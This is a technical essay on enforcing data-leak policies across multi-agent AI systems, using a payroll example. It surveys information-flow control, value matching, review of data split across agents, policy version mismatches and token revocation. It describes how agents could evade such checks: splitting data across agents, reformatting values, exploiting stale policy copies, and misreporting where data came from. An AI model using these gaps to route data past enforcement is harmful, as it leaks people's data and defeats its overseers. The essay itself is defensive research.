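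Rules that track only simple state can block too much. The rule that Kaptein and colleagues suggest for external messages divides the highest sensitivity level reached so far by the maximum possible level. If the overtime file has level 4 out of 5, every later external message scores 0.8, even one containing only a notice that a delivery will be late.

Combining scores from many rules makes this worse. The proposed formula is 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), so 20 rules that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that nobody has yet calibrated such scores against real violations. Their paper contains no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing a product of this kind. For the payroll rule, a plain yes or no seems safer than a score.

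### Following data from source to destination

Information-flow control is more precise. It attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data may go. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from unauthorised recipients, from integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing important actions.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, apply this to several agents by building a graph of events. An event is a message, a tool call or a tool's result, and the graph links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. In plain words, a payroll rule in their system could be:

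- an event carries payroll data if it reads payroll data, or if it depends on an event that carries payroll data
- deny any external send that carries payroll data.

The first line refers to itself, so the label can pass through any number of agents. In the shift example, the phone agent's message depends on the note, which depends on the overtime file, so the system denies the message.

A graph is better than a log for this purpose because it links two events only if information could have passed from one to the other. In a log, an unrelated e-mail may appear just after a payroll read because two agents were working at the same time. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with hidden attacks, Palumbo and colleagues report that their system was about as secure as information-flow control and let agents complete substantially more of their work.

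The graph still overestimates influence, because it treats an agent's later actions as dependent on everything the agent received earlier. Once the phone agent has read the staffing note, the rule above would also block a harmless message about a late delivery. *APPA* (2026) addresses this by letting an agent start a temporary child agent to read restricted material. The child's labels do not pass to the parent, and the child can return only a result in a fixed format. In this example, the result might be the number of workers needed each day.

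OpenAgentFlow, the system of Chen and colleagues, instead checks later actions for sensitive values it has already seen. It stores each value with its source, its type and the event that exposed it. When matching values, it ignores differences in spacing, capitalization and common phone number formats.

In one published trace, an agent looks up a contact. The system blocks a calendar entry that contains the contact's phone number, removes the number and allows the cleaned entry. When an alarm label later contains the same number, the system blocks that too, because cleaning the entry did not delete the stored value. In another trace, the agent looks up the same contact but writes only a meeting time and agenda, and the system allows everything.

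An agent's own report of where data came from is not enough to decide whether to allow an action, because the report can be wrong or forged. In five test cases, an agent claimed that a harmless value came from the contacts app. The correct answer in all five was "allow", because the system had not observed the value coming from that app.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a record of the preceding actions helps, using 200 cases they wrote themselves. They ran the same rules with and without that record in AgentSpec, the rule checker from their earlier comparison. They also tested Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

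| Checker | Correct decisions | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, present action only | 36.5% | 17.0% | 0% |
| AgentSpec, with earlier actions | 90.5% | 94.8% | 23.4% |
| Llama Guard, present action only | 51.0% | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| Llama Guard, with earlier text | 37.5% | 19.6% | 4.3% |
| OpenAgentFlow | 95.5% | 96.1% | 6.4% |

History helped AgentSpec a lot, as expected in a test where many violations depend on earlier steps, but it made Llama Guard worse. Adding earlier text to a classifier's input is therefore no substitute for recording where each value came from.

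OpenAgentFlow's matching fails if the coding agent reads the overtime file through a script that no wrapper covers, because the figures never enter the system's memory. It also fails if the agent replaces individual hours with a total or describes them in words. Payroll data is also hard to match because "12 hours" could come from almost anywhere. In one test, short numbers wrongly matched part of a stored phone number.

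Value matching therefore misses data that agents have changed, while a dependency graph catches it but blocks more harmless messages. The company could use the graph for payroll data, where a leak would do more harm, and value matching for less sensitive data. Both methods must observe the agent's original read of the data. Some designs also use a language model to reconstruct how data flowed between agents. *SafeFlow* (2026) applies fixed rules to a graph built partly from such reconstructions, and notes that the evidence in the graph can vary between runs. The final check is therefore sure to give the same result only when the graph is the same.

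### Reviewing messages together

Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest test of combined review. They split protected objects into pieces and spread the pieces across messages, stored notes and handoffs between agents. In one run, three agents held six, five and five fields of a 16-field incident record, and a coordinator proposed sending the complete record to a support team.

The researchers then kept the pieces and the proposed action the same and changed only whether the reviewing program examined the pieces separately or together. They tested 480 proposals under a policy that prohibited the action and 480 under one that authorised it.

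| Review | Prohibited actions that ran | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece separately | 413 of 480 | 459 of 480 |
| All pieces together | 0 of 480 | 459 of 480 |

Separate review was bound to fail in this test, because the researchers had confirmed beforehand that no single piece would identify the object, and the system let an action proceed when it identified nothing. Refusing all such actions would have stopped the leaks, but it would also have stopped the authorised transfers. The useful result is that combined review stopped every prohibited action without blocking any authorised one.

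These scenarios show how the failure works but give little evidence of how often it happens. In a less controlled test, models wrote their own messages from the assigned pieces, and another model tried to put them together. It recovered and sent the prohibited object in only 3 of 60 cases, all with Gemma3-27B, and combined review blocked all three. The models completed even the authorised version of the task in only 15 of 60 cases. Some of the apparent safety probably came from the models failing to assemble the pieces, so more capable models could leak more often.

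### Counting refusals and completed work together

A system that refuses everything never leaks, so the leak rate alone is a poor measure. Zhang and colleagues pair each prohibited use with an authorised use that the task requires, and score the pair as

C = (1 − D)A

The score is C = (1 − D) × A, where D is 1 if the prohibited use goes ahead, A is 1 if the authorised use succeeds, and each is otherwise 0. A system that refuses everything scores 0 because A = 0, and one that allows everything scores 0 because D = 1. A system scores 1 only if it prevents the prohibited use and the authorised use succeeds.

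The researchers calculate C for each pair before averaging. A system that refuses everything in half of the pairs and allows everything in the other half averages 0.5 for both D and A. Putting those averages into the formula would give it a C of 0.25, even though it got no pair right.

The measure exposed a weakness in content labels. In one experiment, each task contained two values of the same kind, one that the agent had to use and one that it had to withhold. A reviewer given only the kind of data withheld the prohibited value about 88 per cent of the time but never handled both values correctly, because it failed to keep the authorised one. When the reviewer was told which permission belonged to which value, C rose to about 0.97. Adding a program that deleted the prohibited value raised C above 0.99.

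The payroll rule could fail in the same way. The company might have to send a tax summary to an outside authority but keep the salary file inside, and the label "payroll" covers both. The rule needs to specify the particular document and its permitted recipient.

The final version of the system released no prohibited value in 2,304 runs, but this result counts only exact copies. In a separate test, the researchers replaced exact matching with decoders for values that agents had reformatted. Fewer prohibited actions got through in 22 of 40 comparisons, but more got through in eight. In one of those eight, a model returned values in their original format instead of paraphrasing them, and the decoder missed all 12 cases that exact matching would have caught. A reviewer should therefore use both exact matching and decoders.

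### Dividing data among more agents

Combined review also depends on knowing which pieces belong together. Zhang and colleagues varied the total number of agents (N) separately from the number holding part of the record (K). Each combination below had 168 runs.

| Agents (N) | Agents holding data (K) | Runs in which the object was not identified |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 |
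| 16 | 15 | 19 |

Adding agents without data had no effect. When the record was divided among 15 agents, the system could not identify it in 19 runs, and the prohibited action went ahead in all of them. Every field was still available, but the system could not verify that the pieces came from the same record. Ten of the 19 failures came from the team that used only Claude Haiku 4.5, so the effect may depend heavily on the model.

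One remedy is for the enforcement system to record where each piece came from. When agents recorded this themselves and only the data type of each field was specified, the record was complete in 202 of 840 runs. With clear definitions of the fields, it was complete in 834. Even then, in 676 runs at least one agent misreported what an untrusted message had said about permission, or how far to trust it. In a further test, the enforcement system recorded the connections itself, and they were complete in all 480 runs.

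### Leaks that a complete record can miss

Some sensitive facts can be inferred from agents' messages without appearing in any of them, even in pieces. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which three agents separately provide a customer's name, purchases and insurance claims. From these, a questioner can infer that the customer, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. Searching for a stored value would not find this inference because nobody stored it.

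The tests covered 119 scenarios in which an attacking model already had a correct plan for combining the agents' answers, so the results are close to a worst case. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, agents running Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked only 31 to 39 per cent of sensitive questions. Agents that also considered what the questioner might be trying to learn blocked 89 to 97 per cent, but succeeded on only 53 to 62 per cent of harmless tasks. A third group, which shared their histories and let any agent veto an answer, blocked 86 to 90 per cent and succeeded on 66 to 70 per cent of harmless tasks. The main benefit of sharing in this comparison was fewer mistaken refusals.

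Pandey and colleagues prove that some violations are undetectable in any single run. Their example is an assistant that may tell people when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy times affect its answer. It offers 10 o'clock when another slot is taken by an ordinary meeting, and 11 o'clock when the same slot is taken by a confidential interview. Each offer is a truthful statement about a free slot. The violation is that the offer changed with the hidden reason. For any two runs t and t′, the rule requires that

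if authorised(t) = authorised(t′), then disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′)

where the first term covers the task and everything the agent may take into account. A single run always satisfies this, since it agrees with itself. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot detect any violation of the rule.

When nine models judged the individual actions in such examples, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials and the ninth blocked three. When the models saw both runs together, eight detected all 30 violations and Llama-4-Maverick detected 17. These results show a limit on monitoring, but they are not evidence that agents often leak in this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not do so in 80 trials.

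Prevention is easier here than detection. If the phone agent receives only a list of available shifts, it cannot let workers' salaries influence which shifts it offers the supplier, and the company does not need to compare runs to enforce this rule.

### Protecting the shared record

A record that covers every agent gathers the company's sensitive data in one place. OpenAgentFlow has to store a phone number to recognise it later, and a version for payroll would store salaries. An attacker who gained access to the record could take this data without deceiving any of the agents.

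Kaptein and colleagues suggest dividing the audit record in two. Auditors could see details such as which rule applied and what the system decided, while access to message contents would be stricter and limited to incident investigations. The live session state needs protection too. Agents should be able to submit actions for checking but not search that state, or the phone agent could get payroll data by querying the system meant to protect it.

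Storing less also reduces the risk. A flag that marks a task as having read payroll data reveals little if it leaks, but it leads to more mistaken refusals than a record of the actual values. Keeping the record for less time involves a similar tradeoff. OpenAgentFlow's memory is limited to one session, so it would miss a value that an agent reads today and sends in a separate task next week. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes GAAP, a system that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. This can catch slower leaks, but the company must protect a larger store for longer.

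## When agents apply different versions of the policy

A rule can cover every channel and still fail because one enforcement point has an old copy of the policy. Suppose the company replaces version 12 of its policy with version 13, which stops agents from sending overtime totals to the outside accountant. The server gets the new version at noon and the laptop an hour later. The phone is in a warehouse with no signal and gets it the next morning. Until then, the company has a version mismatch, meaning its enforcement points apply different versions of the policy at the same time.

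### How versions come to differ

Some mismatches are deliberate. In a staged rollout, a company installs a new version on a few machines first, so that a badly written rule doesn't halt everyone's work at once. Others arise because a device is offline, or because an enforcement point caches the rules to avoid asking a central server about every action. Updates can also fail. If version 13 contains a rule that the phone's older policy engine cannot load, the phone may keep running version 12 without anyone noticing.

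*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a commercial system in which a central service builds bundles of rules and sends them to policy engines separately from the requests those engines evaluate. An engine's copy of the rules can be out of date, so an "allow" shows only that the action complied with that copy.

Updates are simpler in OpenAgentFlow. Chen and colleagues confirmed in tests after deployment that a new rule needs no change to the agents. But those agents share one enforcement point. A company with separate enforcement points on its server, laptop and phone has to update three copies of the policy.

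The problem is older than AI agents. *Enforcing Policy and Data Consistency of Cloud Transactions* (Iskander, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a salesman, Bob, who proves to a customer database that he works in a particular sales region. The database lets him in and issues him a read credential. His employer then moves him to another region and changes the policy. Before the new policy reaches the inventory database, Bob shows that database his credential and gets access. The inventory database has applied an old policy and relied on a credential based on a job assignment that Bob no longer has.

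### What a mixed fleet permits

If the coordinator can hand an action to any agent, the most permissive version in use governs the whole fleet. Let A₁₂ and A₁₃ be the sets of actions that the two versions allow. While both are in use, the fleet can carry out any single action in

A₁₂ ∪ A₁₃

provided that the agents on each version can reach the necessary data and tools. Nobody has to attack the system for this to happen. When the server refuses to send the overtime totals, the coordinator may simply look for another agent that can send them, and the phone still allows it.

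A restriction takes full effect only when every enforcement point has it. If each of 200 phones independently has a 99 per cent chance of having updated, the probability that all of them have updated is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

A new permission, by contrast, is available to the whole fleet as soon as one machine has it, because the coordinator can send any task to that machine. This undermines staged rollouts. A company that tries out a more permissive rule on a single test machine may wrongly think it has exposed only that machine's work.

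A mixed fleet can also complete a transfer that neither version permits. Suppose the two versions contain these rules instead:

| Action | Version 12 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Read payroll data | allow | deny |
| Send external e-mail | deny | allow |

The company might have written version 12 for the week in which its agents prepare the payroll, and version 13 for the following week, when they write to suppliers. If every agent applies the same version, payroll data cannot leave by e-mail. But the laptop might still have version 12 when the server has version 13. The coding agent can then read the payroll file and pass the figures to the coordinator, which can e-mail them to a supplier, even though each enforcement point has applied its own version correctly.

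Updating every machine at the same instant would not prevent this, because an agent could read the file at 11:59 under version 12 and send the e-mail at 12:01 under version 13. Applying one version to all the steps of a task would prevent it. The payroll rule from earlier sections would also stop the transfer, if both versions contained it and the payroll label followed the data. These two versions rely on separate bans, which protect the data only in combination.

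### View consistency and global consistency

How closely the versions must agree depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Lee and Winslett (2006), in *Safety and Consistency in Policy-Based Authorization Systems (Extended Version)*, studied systems that collect certified facts from several parties over time before deciding on a request. They argued that the consistency required depends solely on the security needs of whoever evaluates the policy, so the other parties have little reason to join elaborate synchronisation schemes. They also showed that the most intuitive notion of consistency can fail to provide basic safety, and proposed stricter ones that an evaluator can achieve with little overhead.

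The company's payroll service can therefore set a stricter standard than a service that lists public holidays. It should also obtain the evidence it needs itself, rather than rely on a supplier's systems to keep up with its policy.

Iskander, Wilkinson and colleagues defined two standards for transactions, which are groups of database operations that either all take effect or all fail. Each time a server authorises an operation, it produces a proof of authorisation. This records the operation, the server, the policy version, the time and the credentials. The set of all these proofs is the transaction's view. In simplified notation, with Pᵢ as the copy of the policy that server i used, the standards are:

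view consistency: ver(Pᵢ) = ver(Pⱼ) for all participating servers i and j

global consistency: ver(Pᵢ) = ver(P) for every participating server i

Here ver(P) is the latest version that exists anywhere. Both standards compare only policies from the same administrator. Applied to a task that involves the laptop and the server, they give these results:

| Laptop | Server | Latest version | View consistent | Globally consistent |
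|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 13 | No | No |
| 12 | 12 | 13 | Yes | No |
| 13 | 13 | 13 | Yes | Yes |

View consistency is enough to stop the e-mailed payroll figures, because one of the two steps fails under either version. Enforcing a newly tightened rule requires global consistency. With view consistency alone, the laptop and the server could both miss the update and, using the same old version, both allow what the company has just forbidden.

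### When to check

An authorisation that was valid at the start of a task may not be valid at the end, so the company also has to choose when to check it. Iskander and colleagues compare four approaches. A database transaction commits when its changes become permanent.

| Approach | During the transaction | Before it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | No checks | Every server evaluates its authorisations, and the versions must match |
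| Punctual | Each server checks its own step, using whatever version it has | As for deferred |
| Incremental punctual | Each step must also match the version used in earlier steps, or the transaction aborts | A check for newer versions, under global consistency only |
| Continuous | Before each step, outdated servers update and the system rechecks all earlier steps | A check for newer versions, under global consistency only |

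Their advice depends on how a transaction's length compares with the time between policy updates. If updates rarely happen during a transaction, deferred checks suit short transactions and punctual checks suit longer ones. If updates are likely, they recommend incremental checks for short transactions and continuous checks for long ones, where undoing the work would take a lot of resources.

These recommendations assume that a system can undo its actions. The 2011 design also assumes that users see no data until the transaction commits. An agent breaks that assumption as soon as it reads a file, because the contents enter the model's input and aborting the task does not remove them. Deferred checks are therefore a poor choice for reading payroll data, although they can work for e-mail if the tool holds each message until the final check.

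*Balancing Performance, Accuracy, and Precision for Secure Cloud Transactions*, a later paper by Iskander, Trainor and colleagues (2014), considers a case closer to this one. In a university's event-booking system, users see data while a transaction is still running. The paper recommends punctual checks for this system, partly because they come before every read and partly because the university seldom changes its policy. For a sales database whose staff often change regions, it recommends continuous checks with global consistency. The company's payroll data seems to need the same checks as the sales database, because agents can work on one task for hours and a punctual check may use an outdated rule.

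### The Two-Phase Validation Commit protocol

Databases commonly use a protocol called two-phase commit to finish a transaction that involves several servers. A transaction manager checks whether every server is ready, and commits the transaction only if all of them are. This is not enough to enforce a policy, because a server's reply does not show which version of the policy the server used.

Two-Phase Validation Commit, which Iskander and colleagues introduced in 2011, adds that information:

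1. The transaction manager asks every participant to prepare to commit.
2. Each participant reports whether its data changes are valid, whether its authorisations hold, and which policy versions it used.
3. If any participant reports invalid data, the manager aborts the transaction.
4. The manager finds the highest version of each policy in the replies. For global consistency, it asks a master policy server for the latest version instead.
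5. If every participant used that version, the manager commits the transaction when all the authorisations hold, and otherwise aborts it.
6. If some participants used an older version, the manager tells them to update and evaluate their authorisations again. It then returns to step 4 with their new replies.

When the laptop reads payroll data under version 12 and the server e-mails it under version 13, both report that their authorisations hold, so ordinary two-phase commit would let the task finish. The new protocol detects the version mismatch and tells the laptop to update. Version 13 doesn't allow the laptop to read payroll data, so its authorisation fails and the manager aborts the task. The e-mail is not sent, provided the e-mail tool was waiting for the manager's decision.

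With view consistency, the participants evaluate their authorisations at most twice. With global consistency, there is no fixed limit if the manager asks for the latest version in every round, because the policy could change again each time. Iskander and colleagues expect this to be rare.

A bigger difficulty for agents is that the manager waits for every reply, so one unreachable phone can hold up a task. The company would need a time limit after which the manager aborts. The protocol also requires each participant to hold its changes until the decision arrives. An e-mail tool can do that, but a shell script cannot once it has started uploading a file.

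### What the checks cost

The 2011 paper gives the maximum number of messages and authorisation checks for each approach. The table shows its formulas for view consistency, where n is the number of participants and u is the number of operations. The numbers in brackets are the values when n and u are both 10.

| Approach | Messages | Authorisation checks |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 6n (60) | 2u − 1 (19) |
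| Punctual | 6n (60) | 3u − 1 (29) |
| Incremental punctual | 4n (40) | u (10) |
| Continuous | u(u + 1) + 4n (150) | u(u + 1)/2 (55) |

The work required for continuous checking grows with the square of the number of operations, because each new one requires rechecking all the earlier ones. The message formula covers the case where each operation involves an additional server, so a company with three enforcement points and a hundred tool calls would send far fewer messages than the formula gives. It could still have to repeat thousands of authorisation checks.

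Incremental checking was the slowest method when Iskander and colleagues measured it for the 2014 paper, although it appears to require the least work in the table. The table's formulas leave out the work of restarting a transaction, and incremental checking aborts the transaction whenever it meets a newer policy version. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated transactions for each combination of settings on a network of 38 computers, then repeated the tests with 75 milliseconds of added delay to imitate a long-distance connection. The longest transactions had 31 to 50 operations on up to 25 servers.

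Deferred checking took about as long as running the same transactions with no authorisation at all. Punctual checking was slightly slower because each local check took 3 to 5 milliseconds. Neither approach slowed down much when policy updates became more frequent. Continuous checking was slower than both but faster than incremental checking. Global consistency was usually a little slower than view consistency because the manager also had to contact the master server.

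These tests measured only speed. Every simulated user had permission for everything, so the tests never triggered the main drawback of deferred checking, which is having to undo forbidden transactions. The delays would matter little to the company's agents, because a model usually takes much longer to choose an action than a server takes to check it. Having to undo an agent's work is a bigger problem, and it may not be possible.

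### Tying versions to data and tasks

Google's authorisation system, Zanzibar, addresses a narrower problem, known as the "new enemy" problem. Suppose the finance department removes a contractor from the list of people who may read a folder, then adds the overtime file to that folder. If a server checks the contractor's request against the old list, he can read a file that was added after he lost access. Zanzibar prevents this by storing a timestamp with each new version of the content and requiring later checks to use permissions at least as recent as that timestamp.

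This is less demanding than global consistency because the server only needs permissions recent enough for the content, not necessarily the latest ones. The company could do something similar by marking the overtime file "version 13 or later". A phone with version 12 could then still handle delivery schedules but could not open the file.

Network engineers have a related standard called per-packet consistency. While they change the rules in a network's switches, each packet must follow either the old rules or the new ones for its whole journey. Engineers can ensure this by installing both sets of rules in the switches and stamping each packet with a version number as it enters the network. They delete the old rules once the last packet with the old number has left.

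Agents could treat tasks in the same way. The coordinator's enforcement point would stamp each task with a version number, and every other enforcement point would apply that version to the task. This gives view consistency without the extra rounds of messages, and it would stop the payroll figures from being e-mailed if both steps belonged to the same task. But if the coding agent saved the figures in a shared note under version 12, a later task under version 13 could still send them. Stamped tasks would also continue to follow old rules after the policy changed. A packet crosses a network in well under a second, but an agent's task may last for days, so the company would need a way to override the stamp for an urgent restriction.

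### Epochs and version vectors

Versions also matter for permissions that the system has issued but no agent has used yet. A policy epoch is a number that increases when policy or authority changes, so that an enforcement point can recognise permissions issued before the change. The simplest method is to increase it with every edit to the policy, but then correcting a spelling mistake in a rule's description invalidates every approval still waiting in a queue.

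Shajari avoids this with an authority epoch, a number kept for each pairing of an agent with a person or organisation it acts for. The number rises by one only when the agent's effective authority changes. Effective authority covers the actions an agent may take and the limits on them, such as a maximum amount.

The epoch can therefore rise even when nobody has edited the policy. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order goes into a queue. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which raises the epoch to 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the enforcement point rejects it because it carries epoch 41. The agent may apply again, but the order must pass the full authorisation process under epoch 42.

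Some changes affect one action but not the agent's general authority. For example, an agent might be allowed to place orders of up to $10,000 and have a separate compliance approval for one $8,000 order. If the compliance department withdraws that approval, the agent's limit stays at $10,000 and its epoch does not change. For such cases, Shajari proposes another number, the authorisation-basis version, which rises when the facts supporting an approved action change in a way that requires a new check.

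A permission can then carry several numbers together, called a version vector. For the $8,000 order it might be

(authority epoch 41, authorisation-basis version 7)

The enforcement point compares each number with the current one and rejects the permission if any is out of date or cannot be verified.

The comparison works only if the enforcement point has the current numbers. A phone that has been offline since epoch 41 would accept an epoch-41 permission because it matches the phone's own record. Shajari therefore lets an enforcement point use a stored copy of the numbers only up to a set age. After that, it must refuse the action or get a new authorisation online. With a ten-minute limit, the phone could still act on information nearly ten minutes old.

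Each agent has one epoch for all its authority, so lowering its trading limit also invalidates its pending approvals for unrelated actions, which are then refused. Separate epochs for different kinds of action would solve this, but Shajari has not built them. Tests of the prototype in a simulated trading system showed that a local gateway rejects orders with an old epoch. They did not cover authorisation-basis versions or enforcement points on several machines, where a mismatch would arise.

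### Rolling out and rolling back a change

When agents apply different versions of a policy, the most permissive version governs the fleet, so restrictions and new permissions need different procedures. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes such procedures as part of AAM/5C, a reference model for companies that let agents run their computer systems. The work is conceptual and contains no measurements.

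One person drafts a permissive change, such as raising a spending limit or allowing a new kind of action, and two others must sign it before the system publishes it under a new epoch. Either signatory can make a restrictive change immediately and tell the others afterwards. The signed policy must already provide for the restriction, such as lowering a limit, and the change later goes through the ordinary process.

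Goujon justifies the difference by saying that a refusal creates no new security risk. A refusal adds no risk of leaks, but a mistaken restriction can still do harm, for example by stopping the company from paying its staff on time. The model therefore monitors how restrictions affect availability.

Changing from version 12 to version 13 in the payroll and e-mail example is restrictive and permissive at once, since it forbids reading payroll data and allows external e-mail. Shajari calls such versions incomparable, because neither is stricter than the other overall. Goujon's two procedures suggest splitting the change:

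1. The company publishes a version 13 that forbids both actions.
2. It waits until every enforcement point has confirmed version 13, and until all tasks that began under version 12 have finished or been cancelled.
3. It publishes version 14, which allows external e-mail.

No agent can send external e-mail while versions 12 and 13 are both in use, or read payroll data while versions 13 and 14 are both in use. Waiting for the old tasks to finish matters because an agent may still hold figures it read under version 12. Saved notes would remain a risk unless they carried a payroll label. The drawback of this method is that for a period agents can neither read payroll data nor send external e-mail, and a phone that stays offline would prolong that period.

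Suppose version 13 contains a mistake and the company wants to roll back to version 12. In Goujon's model, every enforcement point has a minimum epoch and rejects anything older, so it would reject version 12 under its original epoch number. Lowering the minimum would let version 12 back in, but it would also revive old permissions that the company had withdrawn. Goujon's solution is to publish the contents of version 12 under a new, higher epoch and then revoke the permissions issued under version 13.

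Two-Phase Validation Commit needs the same precaution. With view consistency, the manager treats the highest-numbered version as the best one. If the company reinstalled version 12 on most machines but missed one that still had version 13, the protocol would update the others to the faulty version. Publishing the old rules as version 14 avoids this.

### Experiments with changing policies

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a policy changes while agents are working. They switched an action from denied to allowed in some cases and from allowed to denied in others. Each method was tested on 240 cases, and the new policy allowed the action in 120 of them. As in their paired tests, they counted completed work as well as violations.

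| Policy the agents used | Wrong actions carried out | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Cached copy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Current policy, read again before proposing | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Current policy, followed by a version check | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The result for the cached copy follows from the design, in which the new policy was always the opposite of the old one. Agents with the old policy therefore did everything that was now forbidden and nothing that was now allowed. The result is not evidence that cached policies are wrong half the time in practice.

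Rereading the policy removed nearly all the errors and blocked no legitimate work. Adding the version check stopped the one remaining wrong action but also rejected 37 authorised ones. The check required each proposal to be correctly tied to the current policy version and to the earlier messages it depended on, and only 170 of the 240 proposals passed.

The company might accept that tradeoff for payroll data, but it could probably do better. Fewer correct proposals should fail the check if the enforcement system itself records the links between messages, as it did in another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, and also attaches the version number.

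A separate experiment of the same size tested whether agents could recover from a version mismatch. The agents had already written proposals under the old policy, and a version check rejected all of them. This prevented every wrong action but also blocked all 120 authorised actions. The researchers then gave agents a message explaining the mismatch and one chance to repair the proposal. About 79 per cent of the repaired proposals were valid under the current version, but none had the correct version and links, so the agents still completed no authorised actions. Agents that wrote their proposals from the current policy completed all 120.

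Agents had only one attempt and might have succeeded with more. Even so, the results suggest that after such a rejection the system should discard the old proposal, give the agent the current policy and have it plan the action again.

### What a disconnected agent may do

If an agent cannot reach the policy to reread it, the company has to decide whether the agent should stop, continue under its old rules, or continue with low-risk actions only.

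Stopping, the fail-closed choice, is safest for the data, but it lets an attacker halt the agents' work by blocking the connection. Continuing under the old rules keeps the agents working, but an attacker who prefers version 12 to version 13 can keep the phone on version 12 by preventing it from updating.

An agent that loses contact with the company's policy server can still do significant damage. If an internal network fails, for example, the phone may be cut off from the server but still able to reach the supplier's chat over the mobile network. Letting the agent keep applying old rules to payroll data therefore seems hard to defend.

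In Goujon's model, the decision point issues short-lived permissions, called capability envelopes, in advance. Each one covers a small set of actions, resources and quantities. If the decision point becomes unavailable, the local enforcement point can still check actions against existing envelopes, but it cannot create, renew or extend them. Envelopes cover only low- and moderate-risk actions. High-risk actions, such as those with financial effects, need a live decision, and irreversible ones need a person's approval.

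The enforcement point must also have a recent list of withdrawn permissions and refuses the action if the list is older than a fixed limit. If the phone has a new list when it loses contact at 9:00 and the limit is 30 minutes, it has to stop at 9:30, even though its envelope lasts until noon. A longer limit would let the phone keep working, but a withdrawn permission could also do harm for longer. Goujon therefore calls for the service that distributes this list to be more reliable than the policy engine itself.

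Someone has to decide in advance which actions are low-risk, and that classification can go out of date like any other rule. A cautious list for the phone agent might include reading delivery schedules and drafting messages, but not sending them. Drafts are easy to delete, so a mistake made under old rules would do little harm.

When the phone reconnects, it should install the current policy before it accepts new tasks, and the decision point should evaluate every waiting draft as a new action. Until the phone updates, the coordinator's enforcement point can refuse to give it any task that requires a later version. The coordinator's enforcement point should base this decision on a version number signed by the phone's enforcement point, because the phone agent may not have accurate information about which rules apply to it.

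## How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

Suppose every machine in the company has version 13 of the policy, which lets an agent read the overtime file for any task the finance department has approved. At 9:00 the department approves a task for the coding agent, and a server issues the agent a token that expires at 18:00. At 10:00 the department withdraws its approval. The policy has not changed, so every machine still has the latest version, but the file service accepts the token for another eight hours.

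A withdrawn permission can keep working because a token is a stored copy of a past decision. The token saves the file service from asking the finance department about every request, but it shows only that the agent had permission at 9:00. A policy epoch can mark the token as outdated, but only if the file service learns that the epoch has increased. The withdrawn permission therefore keeps working at each service until that service stops accepting the old token.

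### Tokens as cached copies

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares this with a problem inside computer processors. Each processor core keeps copies of data from main memory in a small, fast store called a cache. When one core changes a value, the copies in other caches become wrong, so hardware designers use cache-coherence protocols to stop cores relying on them. In the comparison, a token is a cached copy and a withdrawal is a change to the original. A common protocol, MESI, takes its name from four states, and each has a counterpart for permissions:

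| State | Copy in a processor | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | One core has changed its copy | One agent may pass the permission on |
| Exclusive | Only one core has a copy | Only one agent holds the permission |
| Shared | Several cores have copies | Several agents hold the permission |
| Invalid | No core may use the copy | The authority has withdrawn the permission |

Like a cached copy, an agent's copy of a permission keeps working until the withdrawal reaches it. A model that treats withdrawal as instantaneous leaves out this period, which is when the damage happens. The analogy is weaker when an attacker controls the agent, because a cache follows its protocol but the agent may keep using a token that it should discard.

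### Four ways to end a permission

Parakhin compares four strategies by how many unauthorised operations each permits. An operation is unauthorised if an agent completes it after the authority has begun to withdraw the agent's permission.

- With immediate notice, the authority tells every holder at once that the permission has ended. The agent can continue until the notice arrives, and an agent that is offline can hold up the whole process.
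- With check on use, the agent asks the authority at intervals whether its permission is still valid. Despite the name, it does not ask before every operation.
- With expiry by time, the token stops working after a fixed period.
- With expiry by number of operations, the token allows a fixed number of operations, and the agent must then ask for a new one.

Let v be the number of operations an agent performs per tick, the simulation's unit of time. Let d be the network delay, c the interval between checks and L the token's lifetime, all in ticks, and let n be the number of operations a token allows. For a sales agent that performs 100 operations per tick, the bounds are:

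| Strategy | Most unauthorised operations | Sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | v × d | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Check on use | v × (d + c) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 |
| Expiry by time | v × L | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| Expiry by number of operations | n | 50 |

The first two rows use different network delays. If both used a delay of five ticks, check on use would permit 2,800 operations, and the ranking would stay the same.

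Only the last bound is independent of the agent's speed, and the proof is short:

1. When the authority withdraws the permission, the agent has already used k of the n operations on its current token.
2. It can perform the remaining n − k operations without contacting anyone.
3. It must then ask the authority for a new token, and the authority refuses.
4. The number of unauthorised operations is therefore n − k, which is at most n.

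The speed v does not appear in any step, so an agent that works ten times as fast reaches the refusal ten times sooner, after the same number of operations. If the permission expired by time, the faster agent could complete 60,000 unauthorised operations instead of 6,000.

### The limits of counting operations

In the simulation, the sales agent's results matched all four predictions exactly. This tests the program more than it provides evidence about real systems, because the agent worked at a constant speed and the simulator applied the same rules as the formulas. The size of the gap also depends on the settings, since a token that expired after half a tick would also have permitted 50 operations if the agent never sped up.

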